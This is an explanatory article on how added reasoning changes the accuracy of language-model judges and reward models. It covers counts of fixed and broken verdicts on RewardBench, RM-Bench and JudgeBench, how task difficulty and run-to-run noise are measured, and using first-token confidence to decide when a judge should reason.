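# When Extra Reasoning Makes AI Judges Worse: Task Difficulty, Confidence and Warning Signs

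## Reasoning judges and how harmful overthinking is counted

A *judge* is a language model that evaluates another model's answer. Human opinion has long been the most trusted standard for such evaluation, but people are slow and expensive, and models write far more text than people can read. Judges now rank models on leaderboards and filter questions for new tests. Some also provide the feedback used to train other models, and developers call a judge trained for this purpose a *reward model*.

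A judge can give its verdict in several forms. In pairwise choice, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. In right-or-wrong marking, it accepts or rejects a single answer, often by comparing it with a *reference answer*, which is known to be correct. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the model Llama-4-Maverick to make this comparison because the replies varied too much in format for a simple text match. A judge can also give a score, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise choice is the most convenient form to study because, when the better answer is known, every verdict is either right or wrong, and random guessing would be right half the time.

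Older reward models are mostly *scalar*: they read the text and output a number without written reasoning. A judge that can write text can first analyze the two answers, in what is called its *trace*, and then name the winner. Working through the steps helps models solve more mathematics problems correctly, and it often improves judges' verdicts too. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested one small judge, Qwen3 4B, and found that its verdicts were about ten points more consistent when it reasoned than when it didn't, in a test of verbosity bias, the tendency to reward an answer for being long. But reasoning takes longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one from the same model.

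Sometimes, though, a judge that would have picked the right answer without reasoning picks the wrong one after it. Counting these cases takes care because reasoning also corrects wrong verdicts, and a published accuracy figure combines both effects.

### One judge, two modes

Comparing a scalar reward model with a different model that reasons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two differ in training and often in size. Running one model twice on the same item removes these differences. The judge gives a *quick verdict* immediately in one run and a *reasoned verdict* after writing its trace in the other.

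Some models, such as the Qwen3 family, have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. *SLMJury* (2026) instead gave each judge a budget of either 10 or 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten tokens are enough for a verdict and little else.

Wu and colleagues trained a single judge to give either a quick verdict or one with written reasoning. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages on 20,000 comparisons. First the model learned to give its verdict, A or B, as the first token, so that the quick verdict is whichever letter gets the higher probability. Then they appended the word "tie" to the prompt to switch the model into written reasoning and applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed reply. This second stage changed the quick mode's accuracy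 by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark. The finished system chooses between the modes based on the confidence of the quick verdict, but Wu and colleagues also ran each mode alone on every item, which is necessary for counting the verdicts that reasoning helped or harmed.

In reasoned mode the judge does not see its own quick verdict, only the word "tie". When reasoning "overturns" a verdict here, it means that two runs disagreed, not that the judge was seen changing its mind.

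The tests used three benchmarks, all made of answer pairs in which the better answer is known:

- **RewardBench** is the most widely used and covers chat, safety and reasoning, with the best reward models already close to its ceiling.
- **RM-Bench** covers similar ground with pairs that differ in subtle points of content, and it varies length and formatting to find out whether style misleads the judge.
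- **JudgeBench** asks which of two answers is objectively correct on hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

RewardBench has a known flaw in its mathematics pairs. The preferred answer often puts the final result in a box while the rejected answer does not, so a judge can do well on these pairs without checking any mathematics.

### Waste and harm

The word "overthinking" covers two different problems. One is waste. Aggarwal and colleagues tested hybrid models on simple questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod, with thinking turned on and off. Qwen3-8B got 95.9% right without thinking and 98.1% with it, a gain of 2.2 percentage points for 1,588 thinking tokens per question. For a judge, *wasteful overthinking* means using extra tokens to reach the verdict it would have given anyway. The user loses time and money, but the verdict is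 no worse.

*Harmful overthinking* is extra reasoning that loses a correct answer. The clearest definition comes from work on models that solve problems rather than judge them. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let a model write its full trace, split the trace into steps at the line breaks, and forced the model to answer from every intermediate point, including the very start. When a partial trace already gives the correct answer, the extra steps count as merely verbose if the full trace also gives it, and as harmful overthinking if the full trace ends on a wrong one. By this measure, Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 33% of those in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

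Caldarella and colleagues also found that reducing wasted reasoning does not necessarily reduce harmful overthinking. When they stopped each image-reasoning model as soon as its answer had stayed the same for five steps, average reasoning length fell by about half, from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

Their definition needs adapting before it fits a judge. It credits a model with the correct answer if *any* partial trace produces it, which is far too generous when there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin at each of ten steps would reach the right verdict at least once 99.9% of the time, and any wrong final verdict would then count as a right one abandoned. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation for their own data because harmful overthinking was rarer on multiple-choice questions (11%) than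 on free-form ones (24%), whereas lucky hits should be more common when there are few options. That is a fair point about their benchmarks, but it does little to rule out luck when a judge chooses between two verdicts.

For judges, it is safer to fix the starting point in advance. A case counts as harmful overthinking if the judge's quick verdict is right but its reasoned verdict on the same item is wrong. This definition misses cases where a judge starts wrong, reaches the right verdict while reasoning and then abandons it, but it prevents researchers from picking the most favorable point in the trace afterward.

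### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Each item gets a quick verdict and a reasoned verdict, and each can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Both verdicts may be right, or both may be wrong. The verdict is *fixed* if the quick one is wrong and the reasoned one is right, and *broken* if the reverse is true.

Three quantities summarise the count. Let *a* be the accuracy of the quick verdicts. Let *f* be the share of wrong quick verdicts that reasoning fixes, and *b* the share of right quick verdicts that it breaks. After reasoning, the judge is right on the items it had right and kept, plus those it had wrong and fixed:

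reasoned accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting *a* gives the *net effect* of reasoning:

net effect = (1 − a)f − ab

The first term is the gain from fixed verdicts, and the second is the loss from broken ones. They cancel when a = f/(f + b), the *break-even accuracy*. A judge whose quick verdicts are right more often than that loses accuracy by reasoning.

The formula implies that reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy even when it corrects most of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 95 of 100 items without reasoning. If reasoning corrects 4 of the 5 wrong verdicts but overturns one in twenty of the right ones, the judge gains 4 correct verdicts and loses 4.75 on average, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.25%.

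The same algebra already existed for self-correction, in which a model answers a question and then gets a chance to revise. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models keep a right answer (1 − *b*) and how often they correct a wrong one (*f*). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1% on a second try, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo got worse even though it changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, against 8% for Llama. This is because it started above its break-even accuracy, which works out at about 88%, while Llama started well below its own, 84%.

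If a model revises its answers repeatedly and f and b stay constant, its accuracy settles at the break-even point, f/(f + b), wherever it began. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and checked it on eight models. They call this level an upper bound, which is accurate for a model that starts below it, but a model that starts above it drifts down towards it.

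However, *f* and *b* can change for the same model, depending on the items and the instructions. When Yang and colleagues replaced a neutral request to answer again with one that pushed Llama3-8B to criticise its answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49% on average over three benchmarks, and the share of right answers it made wrong rose from 9% to 32%. We therefore can't tell from a break-even accuracy measured on one benchmark whether reasoning will hurt on an easier one.

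The identity is also useful when a source doesn't publish the full count. In *SLMJury*, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B marked answers to the GSM-Plus mathematics problems with 96.0% accuracy on the 10-token budget and 85.5% on the long one. The extra reasoning must have turned at least 11% of the right verdicts wrong, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens and counted every change of answer from one budget to the next. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the paper lists 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so accuracy should have fallen. Its reported accuracy instead rises from 53.8% to 54.9% over the same range, which means the two sets of numbers cannot describe the same runs. Reported accuracy does dip slightly after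 a peak at 12,000 tokens, but the count of changes is weak evidence for how often long reasoning turns a right answer wrong.

### The count for one judge

Wu and colleagues sorted every benchmark item by whether their Qwen3-8B judge's quick verdict and its reasoned verdict were right. The upper rows below show their counts, and the rates are calculated from those counts using the formulas above.

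| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4,830 | 6,056 | 325 |
| Fixed | 671 | 952 | 180 |
| Broken | 402 | 331 | 127 |
| Both wrong | 67 | 623 | 68 |
| All items | 5,970 | 7,962 | 700 |
| Quick accuracy (*a*) | 87.6% | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| Reasoned accuracy | 92.1% | 88.0% | 72.1% |
| Wrong verdicts fixed (*f*) | 90.9% | 60.4% | 72.6% |
| Right verdicts broken (*b*) | 7.7% | 5.2% | 28.1% |
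| Net effect (points) | +4.5 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Break-even accuracy | 92.2% | 92.1% | 72.1% |

On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right on 452 of 700 items. Reasoning changed 127 of those verdicts (28%) from right to wrong and corrected 180 of the 248 wrong ones (73%), for a net gain of 53 items, or 7.6 percentage points. At these rates, reasoning would lower accuracy only if the quick verdict were right more than about 72% of the time, and here it was right about 65% of the time.

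Reasoning raised the judge's average score on all three benchmarks, with similar gains on RM-Bench (7.8 points) and JudgeBench (7.6 points). But it turned about one in twenty of the judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones on RM-Bench, and more than one in four on JudgeBench. The average can still rise when reasoning introduces many errors, as long as it corrects more than it introduces.

The RewardBench and JudgeBench columns may be unreliable, however, because the reasoned verdict's accuracy barely depends on whether the quick verdict was right. On JudgeBench, the reasoned verdict is right 72% of the time when the quick verdict was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. On RewardBench, the figures are 92% and 91%. When one model judges the same item in both modes, an error in one should make an error in the other more likely. RM-Bench shows this pattern, with figures of 95% and 60%.

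A separate analysis in the same paper, of how well the system picks its mode, also gives different totals for fixed verdicts, with 135 rather than 180 on JudgeBench and 436 rather than 671 on RewardBench. The RM-Bench total is 952 in both. Combined with the accuracies that Wu and colleagues publish for each mode, the smaller totals imply about 84 broken verdicts on JudgeBench and about 170 on RewardBench. The smaller totals are more believable because the larger ones make the two modes' verdicts almost perfectly independent, as would happen if the two lists of verdicts were misaligned when paired, though there may be another explanation.

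On the smaller totals, reasoning broke about 18% of the right quick verdicts on JudgeBench and 3% on RewardBench, and the break-even accuracies rise to roughly 75% and 95%. The net effects barely change, because the counts of fixed and broken verdicts fall by nearly the same number. Relying on the net effect therefore hides whether reasoning broke 84 verdicts or 127. Depending on which totals are used, 12% to 18% of all JudgeBench items had a right quick verdict and a wrong reasoned one. A user who always knew which mode to trust would be right on 84% to 90% of the items, compared with 72% for reasoning every time.

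An average gain can also hide a loss in a whole category of questions. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter version of the same judge scored 2.4 points higher on JudgeBench overall but 5.6 points lower on the benchmark's knowledge questions.

### Broken, or just unlucky?

So far each item has had one quick verdict and one reasoned verdict, but a judge can give different verdicts when it sees the same item again. A model draws each token of its trace at random from a set of probabilities, and a different draw can lead to a different verdict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and separates it from *data noise*, which comes from testing on a limited sample of questions. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not fully remove prediction noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured an average flip rate of 6.4% for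 a judge given identical inputs at temperature zero.

This kind of noise produces broken verdicts even when reasoning has no effect. If a judge is right in 80% of runs on each of 100 items, with or without reasoning, and each mode is run once, then on average 16 items will have a right quick verdict and a wrong reasoned one (0.8 × 0.2), and another 16 will have the reverse. The net effect is correctly zero, but the count includes about 16 false cases of harmful overthinking. Noise inflates both *b* and *f*, most of all on items where the judge is close to undecided.

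Wu and colleagues take the quick verdict from the first-token probabilities, which removes most of the randomness from that verdict but can also hide a near-tie. A judge that puts 51% on A and 49% on B will answer A on practically every run. If A happens to be correct, this counts as a right verdict that later reasoning can "break".

The control for random variation is to run each mode several times on every item. Only disagreement between modes beyond the level found between runs of the same mode is evidence that reasoning affects the verdict. For a single item, the comparison is between the shares of right verdicts in each mode. If the quick runs are right nine times in ten and the reasoned runs four times in ten, reasoning is doing harm on that item. If both are right about seven times in ten, any one pair in which the quick run was right and the reasoned run was wrong is due to chance.

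*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses a modest version of this design. It ran five model families three times in each mode and compared the majority votes. The majority verdict changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the family. Three runs are enough to stabilize a majority vote, but they give only a rough estimate of how much verdicts vary between runs in the same mode. More generally, a few repeats per item can give a precise average over hundreds of items without being enough to label any one item with confidence. For example, if a judge has an 80% chance of being right each time it judges an item, it will still be right four times out of four on 41% of such items.

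The most careful use of repeated runs so far concerns problem solving. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They identified 379 points partway through its reasoning traces where it already had a correct answer. They chose these points without looking at how each trace ended, then had the model continue from each one four separate times. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept its correct answer in all four continuations.

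That is far less harmful overthinking than the 22% and 33% that Caldarella and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different models, questions and counting rules. Caldarella and colleagues searched every step for a correct answer, while Zhou and colleagues checked only every 512 tokens in the early part of the trace and found that closer spacing turned up slightly more losses. Caldarella and colleagues also repeated one experiment with three random seeds and found that the point at which a correct answer first appeared was stable. This supports their measure of how much reasoning a question needs, but it does not show how often a second continuation from the same point would have kept the answer.

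In the Zhou, Rong and Lin experiment, the original traces had ended wrong for 12 of the points, which a single-run count would list as harmful overthinking. In fresh continuations from those points, the model kept the correct answer 48% of the time, against 98% from all the others. About half of the apparent harm therefore disappeared when the model tried again, but these points were still far riskier than the rest.

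The outcome table for the Fast-Slow judge has no comparable set of repeats. Wu and colleagues list eight sampling repetitions at temperature 0.6 in their evaluation settings, but the table puts each item in a single cell, so we can't tell how many of the broken verdicts would break again. Results from 12 mathematics problems and a much smaller model don't justify halving that count. The net effects are more reliable, because noise alone adds to fixed and broken verdicts alike. Still, JudgeBench has only 700 items, so its gain of 7.6 points has a margin of about 5 points either way, treating the items as independent.

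Repeated runs also show whether the harm is spread evenly across problems or concentrated in a few. In *Conserved Verdicts*, Zhou and colleagues ran eight fresh traces on each of 367 problems. In 100 of the 2,936 traces, the model reached a correct answer early but finished with a wrong one. If every problem had carried the same risk, no problem would be expected to show this in five or more of its eight traces, but five problems did. The ten worst problems accounted for 40% of these cases.

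## Easy, hard and ambiguous items

If harm clusters in a few items, as in the *Conserved Verdicts* experiment, it would help to know in advance which ones are risky. A common answer is that reasoning hurts on easy items and helps on hard ones. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that reasoning judges may overthink simple queries and decide wrongly, and Wu and colleagues suggest that overthinking turned some of their own judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones.

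That answer conflates three claims. The mildest is that reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on easy items because the quick verdict is already right, so skipping it saves money and loses nothing. A much stronger claim is that reasoning causes a *net loss* on easy items, so skipping it would also raise accuracy. The third is that reasoning may make more correct verdicts wrong on hard items than on easy ones, but fix so many wrong verdicts that accuracy still rises. There is decent evidence that reasoning helps little on easy items and makes more correct verdicts wrong on hard ones, but the evidence for a net loss on easy items is thin.

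### How researchers measure difficulty

Most studies use a benchmark's own difficulty labels, which mean different things in different benchmarks. RewardBench splits its conversation items into Chat and Chat Hard, and the Chat Hard items include subtle comparisons and pairs designed to trick a judge. RM-Bench bases its labels on style. For each question, it has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in a concise version and in longer, more heavily formatted ones. The same question and mistake can therefore appear in an easy pair, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in a hard pair, where the incorrect answer does.

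Researchers can also measure difficulty by how much the judges agree, calling an item easy when nearly all of them give the same verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, sorted 600 items by how many of their 60 judge configurations gave the same verdict. This is circular, because for 553 of those items they also took the majority verdict as the correct one. If every judge makes the same mistake on one of those 553 items, the item is classed as easy and the mistake is scored as correct.

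Using disagreement between people to measure difficulty avoids that circularity, but different items are hard for people and for models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human raters with model judges on text summaries and found that the two groups can agree on how good the summaries are while differing on which ones are hard to rate. Human disagreement may therefore be a poor predictor of which items are hard for a model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected 10 to 15 human ratings per sentence for sentiment and toxicity, which would have allowed a direct test of reasoning on disputed items. However, they varied reasoning effort only in a separate marking task.

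Finally, difficulty can mean the amount of reasoning an item needs. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a reference model, Qwen3.8-27B, ten times on each item with thinking on. They measured difficulty as the median number of thinking tokens in the runs that ended on the correct answer. This measure is also partly circular because it depends on correct reasoned answers, so it is of little use for items where reasoning regularly goes wrong.

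### Chat and Chat Hard

Jayarao and colleagues ran the most direct test on labelled items in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, and showed each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first. The upper rows below give their overlap figures, which match the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the lower rows are derived from those figures.

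| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93.43% | 56.26% | 81.54% | 79.85% |
| Fixed (only thinking right) | 2.66% | 22.53% | 6.15% | 16.58% |
| Broken (only non-thinking right) | 1.82% | 3.96% | 2.70% | 1.72% |
| Both wrong | 2.10% | 17.25% | 9.60% | 1.86% |
| Accuracy without thinking | 95.3% | 60.2% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| Wrong verdicts fixed | 56% | 57% | 39% | 90% |
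| Right verdicts broken | 1.9% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Net effect (points) | +0.8 | +18.6 | +3.5 | +14.9 |

No category shows a net loss. The gain in Chat is only about six verdicts out of 716 because the judge made just 34 mistakes there without thinking. Thinking fixed a similar share of the wrong verdicts in Chat (56%) and Chat Hard (57%).

Thinking overturned 6.6% of the correct verdicts on the harder conversations in Chat Hard, more than three times the rate in Chat. Some of that difference is probably noise, since both modes sampled their output at random and a judge flips more often on pairs where it is nearly undecided. The rate also doesn't simply rise with how often the judge is wrong without thinking. Without thinking, the judge made far more mistakes in Reasoning than in Chat, but thinking overturned correct verdicts at nearly the same low rate in both.

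The overlap figures in the Reasoning column imply 81.6% accuracy without thinking, but the main results in the same paper give 77.1%. The lower figure would make the net gain about 19 points instead of 15, so thinking improves accuracy either way, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

Jayarao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a fifth of a multilingual version of RewardBench, covering 23 languages. With thinking, average Chat accuracy fell from 93.95% to 93.85%. The Chat score fell in 12 languages, rose in 10 and stayed the same in one, about the split expected by chance. Thinking improved the Chat Hard score in all 23 languages.

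Which items are easy also depends on the judge. On Chat, the supposedly easy set, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 64.0% without thinking and 83.0% with it. On Chat Hard, its score rose only from 44.5% to 46.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern. Reasoning seems to help most on items that a judge gets wrong without it but can work out, and these items differ from judge to judge.

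### The RM-Bench split

On RM-Bench, scalar reward models do better on easy pairs, while generative ones, which write out an analysis, do better on hard pairs. Wu and colleagues use this contrast to motivate a judge that combines quick judgments with reasoning. For example, the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 91.8% on easy pairs and 44.8% on hard ones. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, which reasons before giving its verdict, scored 86.2% on easy pairs and 74.4% on hard ones.

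Generative models have a large lead over scalar models on hard pairs, averaging 59.8% against 47.7% in the full list of models. The scalar models' lead on easy pairs mostly disappears in that list, where they average 81.7% and the generative models 80.5%. The reasoning model BR-RM-Qwen-14B scored 92.0% on easy pairs, higher than every scalar model in the list, and 77.6% on hard pairs.

Even a solid lead for scalar models on easy pairs would be weak evidence that reasoning hurts, because the models being compared were trained differently. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the correct answer is also the more elaborate one, so a judge that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones without checking any content. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, leans in this direction, with 88.6% on easy pairs and 34.9% on hard ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.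 Its high score on easy pairs may come more from a bias toward length and formatting than from any benefit of skipping the reasoning.

The pattern reversed when Wu and colleagues instead switched one trained model between quick verdicts and reasoning. In their 8-billion-parameter judge, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.1 points on easy pairs, 7.7 on normal ones and 5.9 on hard ones. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the gains were 7.8, 6.9 and 5.7 points. The larger judge's quick verdicts were slightly more accurate on hard pairs (81.5%) than on easy ones (79.4%), so the difficulty labels do not match how hard the pairs are for this judge.

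The same thing happens on RewardBench, where reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score by 6.3 points in Chat but only 0.8 in Chat Hard. Jayarao and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Training is a likely reason for the difference. Both groups tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and without reasoning it scored 60.1% on Chat Hard as released but 78.2% after Wu and colleagues had trained it to give quick verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues' untrained model needed reasoning to reach about the same level, 78.8%. The training had apparently already removed many of the mistakes that reasoning would otherwise have fixed. Users therefore can't judge from a difficulty label how much reasoning will help, because that depends on which mistakes the judge still makes without it.

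### Items that need a lot of reasoning

Token counts produce a much steeper curve. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, chooses among options that the caller supplies. It uses a single pass through the network, takes about 0.2 seconds, and writes no text, so it can only give quick verdicts. Yang and colleagues tested it on real decisions such as classifying bank customers' requests, answering yes-or-no questions about medical research, and applying written policies. Most of these tasks don't involve judging another model's answer, but they likewise require reading the material and picking an option.

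Jev was right on 99% of the items for which Qwen3.8-27B used fewer than 250 thinking tokens, and on 50% of those for which it used more than 4,000. Qwen3.8-27B itself, with thinking on, stayed above 94% throughout. Yang and colleagues also split the items by whether Qwen3.8-27B could answer them in one pass. Jev was right on 97.5% of the 646 items that Qwen3.8-27B could answer this way and on 74% of the 92 that it could not. Almost all of Jev's shortfall came from the hard tier of a benchmark called JevBench, whose items involve policies, dates and rules with several steps.

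This is good evidence that quick verdicts suffice on items that need little reasoning. It can't show whether reasoning ever does harm, because the researchers dropped 93 items on which the thinking model was right in at most five of ten runs. They argue that the answer key is doubtful for these items, since Jev got 76 of them wrong and in 68 of those cases chose the same answer as most of the thinking runs. That is plausible for many of the items, but the filter would also remove any item on which reasoning regularly turns a right first answer into a wrong one.

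The results from before this exclusion are more informative. Qwen3.8-27B was right on 79.8% of 831 items in one pass and 88.9% with thinking, and thinking raised the score on every source, including the easiest. The exception was HelpSteer2, which was not part of those 831 items. There, the model had to rate an answer's helpfulness on a five-level scale, and thinking lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 32.7%. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 42%, so neither figure is much evidence of good judgment.

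Yang and colleagues also built a test that avoids both kinds of circularity in measuring difficulty. They wrote logs in which a user joins and leaves projects, mixed in entries about other users, and asked which projects the user belonged to at the end. A program computes the correct answer, and difficulty is the number of updates the model must combine. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B answered every one-update question correctly with or without thinking. On questions with two or more updates, thinking raised its accuracy from 77% to 96%.

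The difficulty came from interference between similar entries. When the researchers removed the other users' entries, Jev answered every question correctly, even with sixteen updates. When they replaced those entries with essay text of the same length and moved the target user's entries to the end, it still got 99% of the sixteen-update questions right, so a long input is not necessarily hard.

### Ambiguous items

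Ambiguous items are different from very hard ones. The study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff comes closest to testing this distinction. Ten models, each given the reference answer, marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Although the questions were hard, the judges mostly just had to decide whether two answers matched, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average.

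The 60 configurations combine the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, low and the default of medium. Both levels allow some reasoning, so this is a comparison of less with more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff then divided the items by agreement:

- On 429 items all 60 configurations gave the same verdict. Every judge is right here by definition, so effort can neither help nor hurt.
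- On 124 "near-agreement" items at least 90% of the configurations agreed, and the majority verdict again served as the correct one.
- On 47 "ambiguous" items fewer than 90% agreed, and the researchers settled the correct verdict by hand.

Overall accuracy was 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. The corresponding figures were 96.8% and 96.1% on near-agreement items, and 64.2% and 64.5% on ambiguous items. None of these differences was statistically significant.

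Extra reasoning had no consistent effect on ambiguous items across the ten models. Default effort did worse than low effort for five, better for four and the same for one. GLM-5.3 looks like a case of overthinking on these items, with 60.3% correct at default effort and 64.5% at low effort, but that is 56 errors against 50 in 141 verdicts, a gap that chance easily explains. On near-agreement items it did better at default effort, 99.2% against 96.8%. If anything, this pattern is the opposite of the common claim, since extra reasoning goes with a worse result on the harder items. Two other models made fewer errors on ambiguous items at default effort than at low effort, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 42 against 51 and gpt-oss 120b with 24 against 29.

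GLM-5.3's gap on near-agreement items is more striking, with 3 errors in 372 verdicts at default effort against 12 at the other effort level. Two other models also did clearly better on these items at default effort. Qwen 3.8 27B made 5 errors against 16, and GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 against 35. But four of the ten models did worse at default effort, and each model's verdicts are not independent because they come from the same 124 items under three prompts. The significance stars beside some models' scores in the study mark models that fall below the subset average, so they don't show whether the differences between effort levels are significant.

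Changing the effort level changed 13.5% of the verdicts on ambiguous items and 4.8% on near-agreement ones. Since the error totals barely differ, these changes must have nearly cancelled out. On the ambiguous items, about 97 verdicts were right at low effort and wrong at default effort, and about 93 went the other way. Extra effort therefore turned roughly 7% of all ambiguous verdicts from right to wrong, compared with 2% on near-agreement items.

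This fits the claim that reasoning breaks more verdicts on hard items, as does the high share of broken verdicts on JudgeBench in the previous section. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers defined ambiguous items, which were those whose verdicts varied. Without repeated runs at the same effort level, we also can't tell how many of the changes were related to effort.

### When easy items do lose

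*SLMJury* reports the clearest net loss on easy items. Besides its large drop on GSM-Plus, the small judge Qwen2.5-3B also lost accuracy on GSM8K, from 96.1% with ten tokens to 92.9% with the long budget. Both sets were easy for this judge, going by its accuracy. However, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge started almost as high on Chat and lost no accuracy. A high starting score makes a net loss possible, but the loss occurs only if reasoning changes more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

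*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict with the same judges told to give only the verdict. Without the explanation, most judges, including many strong ones, were less consistent on the easy set, and the paper calls reasoning "a necessary sanity check for clear-cut comparisons." On the hard set, weaker judges often became much less consistent without reasoning, while a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since it can repeat the same mistake every time. But if reasoning generally confused judges on easy comparisons, we would expect them to be more consistent without it.

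Reasoning is usually thought to hurt on easy items because a judge that could have decided on one plain fact looks for more criteria and gives weight to some that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues propose this explanation based on individual cases from their comparison of Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning. In another of their cases, the judge caught an arithmetic error with reasoning that it had excused without it. Reasoning added nothing when the better answer was obvious.

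Their example of harm is a medical multiple-choice question about testing a patient's vibration sense with a tuning fork. Without the reasoning mode, the judge correctly preferred answer B, which chose option D. The reasoning judge criticized B for dwelling on the patient's dominant arm and not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It then concluded that the correct option was I and preferred answer A.

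The reasoning judge did raise side issues, but the case only weakly supports the theory. The judge may simply have got the medicine wrong, and its remarks about arms and frequencies may have made no difference. The other judge's success also looks partly lucky, because it favoured B largely for being more detailed and for committing to one option. Nor is the item easy, since it comes from the college-level knowledge questions in JudgeBench. Both judges were right on the easy case in the same collection, where one answer attributes the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge without the reasoning mode also wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the comparison is between short and long analysis.

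*SLMJury* offers a different explanation for its losses in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B's errors at the long budget were concentrated among answers with partly correct working but a wrong final result. The judge followed the student's plausible steps to the wrong verdict instead of checking the result independently. Such items can mislead a judge that reads the working, even if they are easy for one that looks only at the final number.

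These two explanations predict different mistakes. A judge that widens its scope would often mark down good answers over side issues, while one that follows the student's working would mostly accept wrong answers. The Qwen2.5-3B errors fit the second pattern. Counting false rejections and false acceptances among the broken verdicts would help show which problem a given judge has.

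## The judge's confidence before it reasons

Difficulty labels are a poor guide to when reasoning will help, because different items are easy for different judges. A judge's confidence in its quick verdict avoids that problem because it is specific to that judge and item, and a user can check it before paying for reasoning. Several systems now use reasoning only when this confidence is low. This saves a good deal of money, but there is much less evidence on whether confidence also identifies the correct verdicts that reasoning would make wrong.

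### Reading confidence from the first token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the prompt tells the judge to begin with A or B, the more probable of those two tokens at the first step is the verdict, and the gap between their probabilities is the verdict's strength. A judge that puts 0.90 on A and 0.10 on B picks A with a gap of 0.80, while one that puts 0.52 on A and 0.48 on B picks A with a gap of only 0.04.

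Researchers report this strength on different scales. Some use the gap between the two probabilities, |P(A) − P(B)|, some use the larger probability, and some use the logarithm of their ratio, |log(P(A)/P(B))|. When the two probabilities add up to 1, each measure can be calculated from any of the others. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give a gap of 0.80 and a log ratio of 2.2.

The alternative is to ask the judge how sure it is. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models that were solving problems to rate their uncertainty from 0 to 100, or to choose one of five phrases from "very sure" to "very unsure". The judge's reply is generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the verdict.

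*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, which returns a probability for each option and writes no text, with language models that had to state such probabilities themselves. On RewardBench, 21% of Jev's wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more, compared with 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, the figures were 12%, 25% and 68%.

Stated confidence can still be informative. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong verdict on JudgeBench, GPT-6's stated probability was higher for the right verdict 91% of the time and Jev's 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-6 ran with low reasoning effort, not with reasoning off, so its stated probability doesn't cleanly measure confidence before reasoning.

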